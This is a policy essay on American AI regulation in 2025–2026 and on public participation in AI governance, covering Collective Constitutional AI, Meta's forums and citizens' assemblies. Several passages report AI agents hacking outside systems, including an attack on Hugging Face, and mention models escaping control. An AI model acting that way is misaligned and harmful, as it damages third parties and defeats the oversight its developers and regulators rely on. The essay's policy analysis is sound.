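The AI measures that came closest to passing Congress in 2025 would have removed rules. The Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) attributes to Senator Ted Cruz. House Republicans later considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill. They then backed away, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. Hawley and two other Republican senators were among those who had opposed the idea.

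In December Trump tried to get some of the same result without Congress. He ordered federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including broadband money, as Mollenkamp explains in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month.

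### Export controls and a guest list, May and June 2026

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws extremely quickly. By early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The trade publication PPC Land reported that a draft of the order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release.

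Trump cancelled the ceremony after last-minute lobbying by technology executives and Sacks, according to Duncan and Zakrzewski (2026) in *The Washington Post*. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed a version with a voluntary 30-day review. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House boasted of having eliminated Biden's "overreaching" policies. Yet the new order rested on much the same idea as Biden's, that the government should know about powerful models before the public can use them.

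On 12 June, ten days after the voluntary system began, the government bypassed it. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut down both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security noted in a legal analysis that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic thought there had been a misunderstanding, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

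Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its newest model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. No American company had released a frontier model that way before, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). On 26 June officials let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. On 30 June they lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a security review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

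One executive called this "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Altman and Amodei had both asked for government to have this kind of power, Amodei only two days before the export controls, but they wanted it to come with set tests and procedures.

By the end of June, executives were telling Politico that they wanted formal regulation because the improvised kind was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Paul Lekas, who handles public policy for a trade association that represents leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process". A company can want written rules so that it knows which products it will be allowed to sell next month, even if it neither fears AI nor wants to crush startups. At least some of the 2026 calls were therefore a response to government action, so we can't assume that the calls always caused the action.

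The same executives were afraid to complain openly in case the government retaliated with more controls, but some senators did complain. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democrats asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

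### The refusal to act in September

In June, reporters at Semafor found it hard to imagine Congress reaching a deal on AI, partly because Trump's order had disrupted talks already under way. In July, Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require tests of frontier models before release. He wrote of the technology in a draft speech that "we're not putting this genie back in the bottle", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

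In early September, Anthropic disclosed that people had tried to use its models to develop biological weapons, and this, coming after Coxon's resignation, added to calls for Washington to act, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*. Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September.

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes several proposals from legislators. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrow bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not understand. He also agreed with Sacks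 that companies worried about the pace could slow down on their own.

Trump was blunter. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that whoever wins AI wins. The next day he called the danger a hoax. The Associated Press wrote that the industry's warnings were "slamming into political intransigence in Washington" (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, PBS News, 2026).

### The White House accord

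Johnson got the summit he had asked for on 29 September. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had just ordered the government to use that term in place of "AI".)

Each company promised to keep "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether they worked, and to set up a board committee to review its internal and external auditors' reports, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The controls are supposed to track a model's capabilities and alignment, and to stop it from hacking into other people's systems, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

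Nobody enforces the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But a company can police a rival only if it can see what the rival is doing, and the accord sends auditors' reports to each company's own board. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. As Duball noticed, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

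The companies had made similar promises to Biden in 2023, and the Associated Press noted that they were already doing some of what they agreed to. The independent audit of internal controls and the board committee go further than the 2023 promises, but neither would help much at a company whose leaders ignored bad news. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

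The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled.

Courts may do some of the enforcement. Two organisations have filed a class action against OpenAI under a California computer fraud law over the attack on Hugging Face. They argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If they win, other developers will have a stronger reason to keep their promises than the accord gives them.

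### A task force, China and an election

Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House saw AI mainly as a national security matter. By the end of November, the force had not led to any binding rule.

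The United States made a little more progress with China. After a summit in September, it announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". According to the Chinese account, AI should always stay under human control. Bessent added that the two leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement of this. The incident channel is the most useful part so far, because it could exist without much trust between the two sides. It still falls well short of the coordination on the pace of development that Amodei requested, and even further short of the inspectorate OpenAI proposed in 2023.

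Trump's language on AI regulation softened and then hardened again. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put America far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful handling, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Between his hoax post and that speech, his party lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats won by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. But it found that candidates backed by pro-safety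 groups had done well, while the industry's campaign groups had done poorly. It thought a strong federal law had become much more likely.

A bill still needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so many Republicans would have to join. Before the election, Basu expected no consensus on federal regulation until early 2029, whoever won. Without Trump's support, the new majority can still attach conditions to spending bills that he needs and subpoena the companies for the internal documents that outsiders lack.

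### Whether the record fits panic or capture

| Government action | As evidence of panic | As evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Weak: five months after the extinction statement, with light duties | Weak: no licences, and little burden on small companies |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | None | Some: it suited companies that disliked state laws |
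| Voluntary review, 2 June 2026 | Weak | Some: the review shrank from 90 days to 30 after lobbying |
| Export controls, 12 June 2026 | Strong: sudden, broad, unexplained and gone in 18 days | None: they hurt a leading developer |
| Restricted launch of Sol, June 2026 | Some | None |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | None | Some: it suited companies that preferred to regulate themselves |

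The June export controls look most like a panicked rule, but the public had almost nothing to do with them. The Next Web, drawing on Politico's reporting, said that Amazon's chief executive took security concerns to Bessent, and the controls followed. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it seems unlikely that the aim was to damage a competitor. If anyone panicked, it was officials, as Clarke and Chess would have expected. Dean Ball, who had written Trump's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, called the officials' concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought they were probably overreacting. Outsiders cannot check whether they were, because the government never explained the danger. The quick reversal could mean that the controls were unnecessary, or that Anthropic fixed the problem.

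Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, thinks officials overreacted because they had not taken the risks seriously enough earlier. They had not prepared or hired experts, so they had to improvise when a frightening model arrived. Khan has an obvious interest in praising the Biden administration's approach, but his explanation fits the order of events. An administration that had spent its first year removing rules imposed the harshest restrictions any American government had put on AI models. If he is right, dismissing the warnings as fear-mongering did more to produce a hasty rule than issuing them did.

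Nothing comparable followed the September warnings. The Patriot Act took 45 days, but eleven weeks after Amodei's essay the United States had only a voluntary accord and a task force. Congress did not pass the Sanders and Casar bill, the sort of drastic proposal one would expect from a frightened legislature. The calls had not led to rash laws, though voters may still have been frightened, since a president who thinks the danger is a hoax can veto what the public wants.

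As for regulatory capture, no federal action since 2023 has burdened startups in the way Sacks predicted. The state transparency laws come closest to what a developer requested, and they mostly spare small companies. Events fit somewhat better with what most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried about, which was the weakening of rules. Industry lobbying preceded the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, and the accord left the companies to supervise themselves. But it isn't clear that the shorter review harmed the public, since a longer one would also have kept useful security tools from the people who defend hospitals and banks.

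Sacks's prediction could still prove right. A law that took as long as Sarbanes-Oxley would pass in about May 2027, and Anthropic's October draft shows that a developer's call for regulation can lead to a text with some clauses that are very convenient for the developer.

### What moved policy

National security is the most likely explanation for the US government's actions, at least in the first half of 2026. Amodei published a long warning in January, but the White House showed no sign of changing its policy. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and within about a month officials were planning to review models before release. The June order and the export controls both concerned security, and officials had a specific capability to worry about.

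But officials learned about that capability from Anthropic, which built the model, tested it and kept it from the public. Because Anthropic supplied the evidence for the security concern, we cannot separate that concern from the company's warning. We can fairly conclude that a demonstration prompted the government to act when an essay had not. We would learn more from a case where the government discovered a dangerous capability by itself, or where a developer demonstrated one unrelated to security.

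The effect of agent incidents is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and for two months the federal government mostly talked. In September, Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed the attempts to develop biological weapons, Amodei published his essay, and polls found most Americans worried. The accord came 17 days after the essay and five weeks before the election, so its timing doesn't show what prompted it. Reporters gave different explanations. According to the Associated Press, the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears, while Duball traced the whole push for safety to the attack on Hugging Face.

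The hacking incidents in July probably shaped the accord's text, even if the election explains why Trump wanted an agreement when he did. The companies promised to stop their models from hacking other systems. They did not promise to slow down, which Amodei had asked for, or to do anything about jobs and data centres, which bothered voters more.

Two accounts are the clearest signs that warnings from inside the industry changed anyone's mind in Washington. People close to the talks on the Klobuchar bill told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill, according to IAPP. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that development must slow down. But Rogers was running in a closely divided state where he could expect most voters to agree with him, so public opinion may also have influenced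 him. Neither the talks nor Rogers's change of mind had led to a law by the end of November.

### Whether officials stop listening

TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes a remark Vance made in September. The columnist complained that none of the executives had named a model that would be delayed because of their concern. If officials hear the same plea every few months and see the companies carry on, they might reasonably start to ignore it.

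Research on tornadoes suggests that people discount warnings after false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

But forecasters lose credibility when a predicted tornado doesn't come, not when nobody acts on the warning. AI developers warned for years about systems that would escape control and attack computers, and in July 2026 a limited version of that happened. Officials should now trust them more on that subject, though their warnings about extinction remain untested. The columnist had a different complaint, that the companies' conduct made them look insincere, and it became weaker within two weeks when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

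The record since 2023 does not show officials steadily losing interest either. The American government responded within months in 2023, reversed itself in 2025 after a change of president, and responded again in 2026, when the warnings were more frequent than ever. Sacks and Trump rejected the September warnings, but they had never accepted the earlier ones, so repetition cannot have put them off.

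A better test for fatigue is to follow people who took the warnings seriously at the start. Hawley was the senior Republican at the May 2023 hearing where Altman asked for licences. That autumn he helped write the licensing outline, which Congress did not act on. In September 2026 he was leading an investigation into AI's "existential risk". He is only one senator, but he has heard these warnings more often than most members of Congress.

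## How much say the public has been given

A federal law could give Americans the say in AI that Amodei thinks society must have, but Congress has not yet passed one. Companies can also involve the public in their decisions without waiting for a government. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on public deliberation by 2024. How much say the participants had depends on which decision the company asked them about and whether it had to follow their answer.

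### Arnstein's ladder

Officials may hold a public meeting with no intention of changing their plans. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in renewing poor neighbourhoods. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens.

| Rung | What people can do | Arnstein's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Attend, while officials try to win them over | Nonparticipation |
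| 2. Therapy | Attend, while officials try to correct their attitudes | Nonparticipation |
| 3. Informing | Learn what officials plan | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions that officials may ignore | Tokenism |
| 5. Placation | Advise from a seat on a committee, while officials decide | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats on the body that decides | Citizen power |
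| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Citizen power |

Arnstein thought that participation without power frustrates people and lets officials claim to have considered every side. She illustrated this with a poster by French students that conjugates "to participate" but ends with "they profit" instead of "they participate".

The ladder measures only power, so a badly informed or unrepresentative group could reach the top rung. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a six-level scale for AI. At level 0 the company decides alone, and at level 1 the public advises it. At level 2 the public writes a rule that takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3 the company has no veto. At level 4 it must also hold a binding process whenever a set condition is met, such as an upcoming model release, and at level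 5 the public controls when and how such processes happen. Ovadya and colleagues recommend the higher levels only where participants are representative and well informed, since a company could otherwise bind itself to a poor decision.

### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. Its own employees had chosen the principles, and in 2023 the company ran an experiment to see what the public would choose. Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in unusual detail.

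A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to have read about generative AI recently and discussed it with friends or family, because many people in earlier trials had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. The sample therefore left out Americans who paid little attention to AI, though AI may affect them just as much.

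Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and anyone who had voted on 30 could add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Anthropic disclosed in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the project, that one of the rejected statements would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Participants could discuss how a chatbot should answer but not who should be allowed to use it.

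Software sorted the voters into two groups, of 708 and 386 people, by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement supported by 90% of each group would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One supported by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller would score only 0.57, although about 83% of all participants agreed with it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was about 0.72, which a statement would reach with roughly 85% support in each group.

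The process that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as a kind of majority rule was stricter than that, because the smaller group could block what most participants wanted. But it discarded the subjects on which people disagreed most. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare, failed to qualify. The process therefore left unresolved the kind of disagreement for which people mainly need democratic procedures.

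The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI model chose whichever of two answers better fitted a principle, and the chatbot learned to give answers like the chosen ones. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one drawn from the public's statements and the other written by Anthropic.

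About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well in tests of knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%), but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. It was also more likely to answer some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer.

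Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. Both models' opinions were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, even though one constitution came from a broad sample of Americans. The models' shared earlier training may have influenced this leaning more than their constitutions did.

Anthropic never released the public's model. In 2024 it used one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to train Claude 3. Half the public's concepts were already in Anthropic's constitution, but the company chose which of the others to adopt.

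Anthropic's later consultations have been less ambitious. Its *Claude's Constitution* says the current document describes the company's own intentions and is "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write the January 2026 version, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. In May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reported discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One participant told Scientific American that everyone at his meeting was keen to listen, but there was also "a question of what do we do with this information".

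### What OpenAI and Meta asked

OpenAI announced a programme called "Democratic inputs to AI" in May 2023, days after its leaders wrote that the public should oversee the most powerful systems. It gave $100,000 each to 10 of the nearly 1,000 teams that applied, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The teams found that opinions could change from day to day and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to complement government regulation, not replace it, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*. In January 2024, OpenAI formed a team to continue the work, Malay Mail (2024) reported.

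The team's main published result, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. To compare their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but OpenAI had already trained it on human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training and not from the Spec. People disagreed with the model most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

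OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. The company also said that public input was less likely to change more fundamental rules.

Meta has run the longest series of consultations, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing materials, talk in groups of 8 to 10, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. The 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the results influenced what its chatbots remember about users, what they disclose and how neutral they are by default. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta would have made the same choices anyway.

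In November 2025, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that public participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if users had to approve each final action.

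| Project | What people could influence | Who made the final decision | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Principles for a chatbot | Participants' votes, after moderation, for a research model; Anthropic for Claude | Near partnership for the research model; consultation for Claude |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Experiments in setting rules for AI | OpenAI | Consultation at most |
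| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | How chatbots and agents treat users | Meta | Consultation |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Default answers on sensitive subjects | OpenAI | Consultation |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Safeguards and user controls for agents | Each company for itself | Consultation |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | No specific decision | Anthropic | Consultation |

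None of these projects let the public decide whether to build a system, how fast to develop it or when to release it. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their project did not cover a company's organisation or governance, and worried that it might distract from public input on those subjects. According to Meta's website, the company asked 550 people in November 2025 who should make the rules for wearable technology, but this was still a consultation.

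Ovadya and colleagues think the case for letting the public make a decision is strongest when the decision affects third parties who cannot easily opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the effort. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. By these standards, companies have consulted people about the wrong things. Users can often change a chatbot's tone or memory in its settings, but nobody can opt out of existential risk, which is the basis of the argument for public consent. The companies may have started with chatbots because mistakes there do little harm. That is a sensible reason for a first experiment, but it is harder to defend after three years.

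A company can choose to give up a decision. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues place this arrangement at level 4, although the board's members are not representative of the public. They put Meta's forums on AI at level 1, the same as Collective Constitutional AI, even though two of the researchers worked at Meta. A frontier developer could give a similar board, with members drawn by lot, the power to delay a release.

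### Assemblies run by governments and campaigners

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, held a small one alongside the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Its 11 members asked for a global body on AI that would include citizens as well as governments and experts. The British government had not commissioned the assembly and did not have to respond.

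Belgium's government convened 60 residents for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI, while the country held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. The residents were fairly hopeful about AI but wanted it to remain under human control. Negotiators had already agreed on the text of the EU AI Act in December 2023, so the panel was too late to influence the most important European decision on AI.

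Taiwan has the best claim that consulting the public influenced a law. In March 2024 its digital ministry held an online deliberation with about 450 people on AI and false information, including fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes of celebrities. Participants supported requiring online platforms to verify advertisers' identities. In July the legislature passed a law that required this and made platforms that failed to act liable for some victims' losses. Frazier (2026) interviewed Audrey Tang, who was digital minister during the deliberation, in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Fraud was already a major public complaint, so the law might have passed anyway. But unlike Belgium's government, the ministry asked people about a specific problem before the legislature voted.

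American deliberations have had less official standing. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law. It compared their answers with those of control groups, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. This is a good way to find out what informed voters would think, but no legislator had promised to act on the answers.

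Campaigners now want a permanent role for such assemblies. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition with Connected by Data as its secretariat, recommended ways to include citizens in the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who had advised OpenAI on its grants, went further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published eleven days after Amodei's first pacing essay. She wants an assembly representing all of humanity, independent of companies and governments, to set the pace of frontier AI, a decision that every company has kept to itself.

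### Whether ordinary people could decide

After a few weekends of study, an assembly member could not check whether a model was close to automating AI research, and neither could most senators. Supporters of assemblies usually answer that experts should estimate a risk and the public should judge whether it is worth taking. If evaluators thought a new model had a 2% chance of escaping control, people could decide that 2% was too much without understanding machine learning. But experts disagree enormously about such numbers, so an assembly would have to decide which experts to believe. The residents' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced the same problem over recombinant DNA and still reached a workable answer.

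People change their minds when they deliberate. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that opinions on some questions moved by as much as 20.5% in its 2023 forum. Meta took this as a sign that participants understood the proposals better. It could also mean that the briefing materials, which Meta helped to prepare, were one-sided. For the 2025 forum, non-profits and academics checked the materials for balance. This check would matter far more if the forum's result were binding.

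Speed is a more serious problem. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out that companies are already deploying agents while people debate how much freedom to give them, so that "decisions are de facto being made". An assembly could not approve every training run, but it could decide in advance what evidence a company must produce before crossing a capability threshold of the kind OpenAI proposed in November. Some decisions could also wait for an assembly to meet. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, which is longer than the three weekends Belgium's panel needed, although recruiting people and preparing evidence would take months unless a standing body already existed.

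Developers would also have to show an assembly confidential information. Anthropic is very unlikely to give hundreds of strangers the evidence it redacted from METR's report. American courts sometimes close a hearing to protect trade secrets while the jury stays in the room, so ordinary people can handle confidential evidence. A small panel could do the same if its members faced penalties for leaking. The rest of the public would then have to trust the panel's judgement without seeing all its reasons, much as readers of the report now have to trust METR.

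The companies have not settled on one public to consult. Anthropic asked Americans, and OpenAI asked English readers in many countries. A world assembly of 1,000 people with seats in proportion to population would have about 40 American members and 170 Chinese members. Americans might refuse to let such a body slow their companies, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to say what they think. Small groups are also less reliable samples. In a random sample of 60 people, the share who hold an opinion can differ from the public's by about 13 percentage points through chance alone, compared with 3 points in a sample of 1,000.

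### The case for leaving it to legislatures

Many people think elected legislatures already exist to make decisions like these. A legislature can compel companies to obey and weigh AI against other uses of public money. Voters can also remove legislators if they dislike the result, which they cannot do with people chosen by lot. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in "Democracy without Shortcuts" (2020) that giving such a group the final decision would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. A random sample resembles the public at first, but its members then learn things others have not, and may end up with opinions most people would reject.

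Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but consider it insufficient, because companies know more about their systems and can act sooner than governments, their products cross borders, and some governments are not democratic. These are good reasons for a company to consult people early, but much weaker reasons to accept consultation in place of a law. A company that chooses the question, the participants and what to do with the answer can always avoid a subject that threatens its business.

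Legislatures have not always consulted widely either. Democracy Technologies complained that the Senate's 2023 AI forums featured Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg while the broader public played no active part, although union and civil-rights leaders did attend. Many people also have little confidence in politicians. In surveys in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local representatives. Senators also can't learn what voters think about superintelligence from votes cast because of food prices.

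An assembly can advise a legislature without replacing it. In 2017, 99 Irish citizens chosen by lot recommended changing the constitution so that parliament could legalise abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The American constitution does not provide for national referendums, but Congress could require an AI regulator to ask an assembly how much risk is acceptable, and then either follow the answer or publicly explain why not. Arnstein would still call that placation, because the regulator could refuse. Congress would have to let the assembly negotiate or set the limit to reach the rungs she called citizen power.
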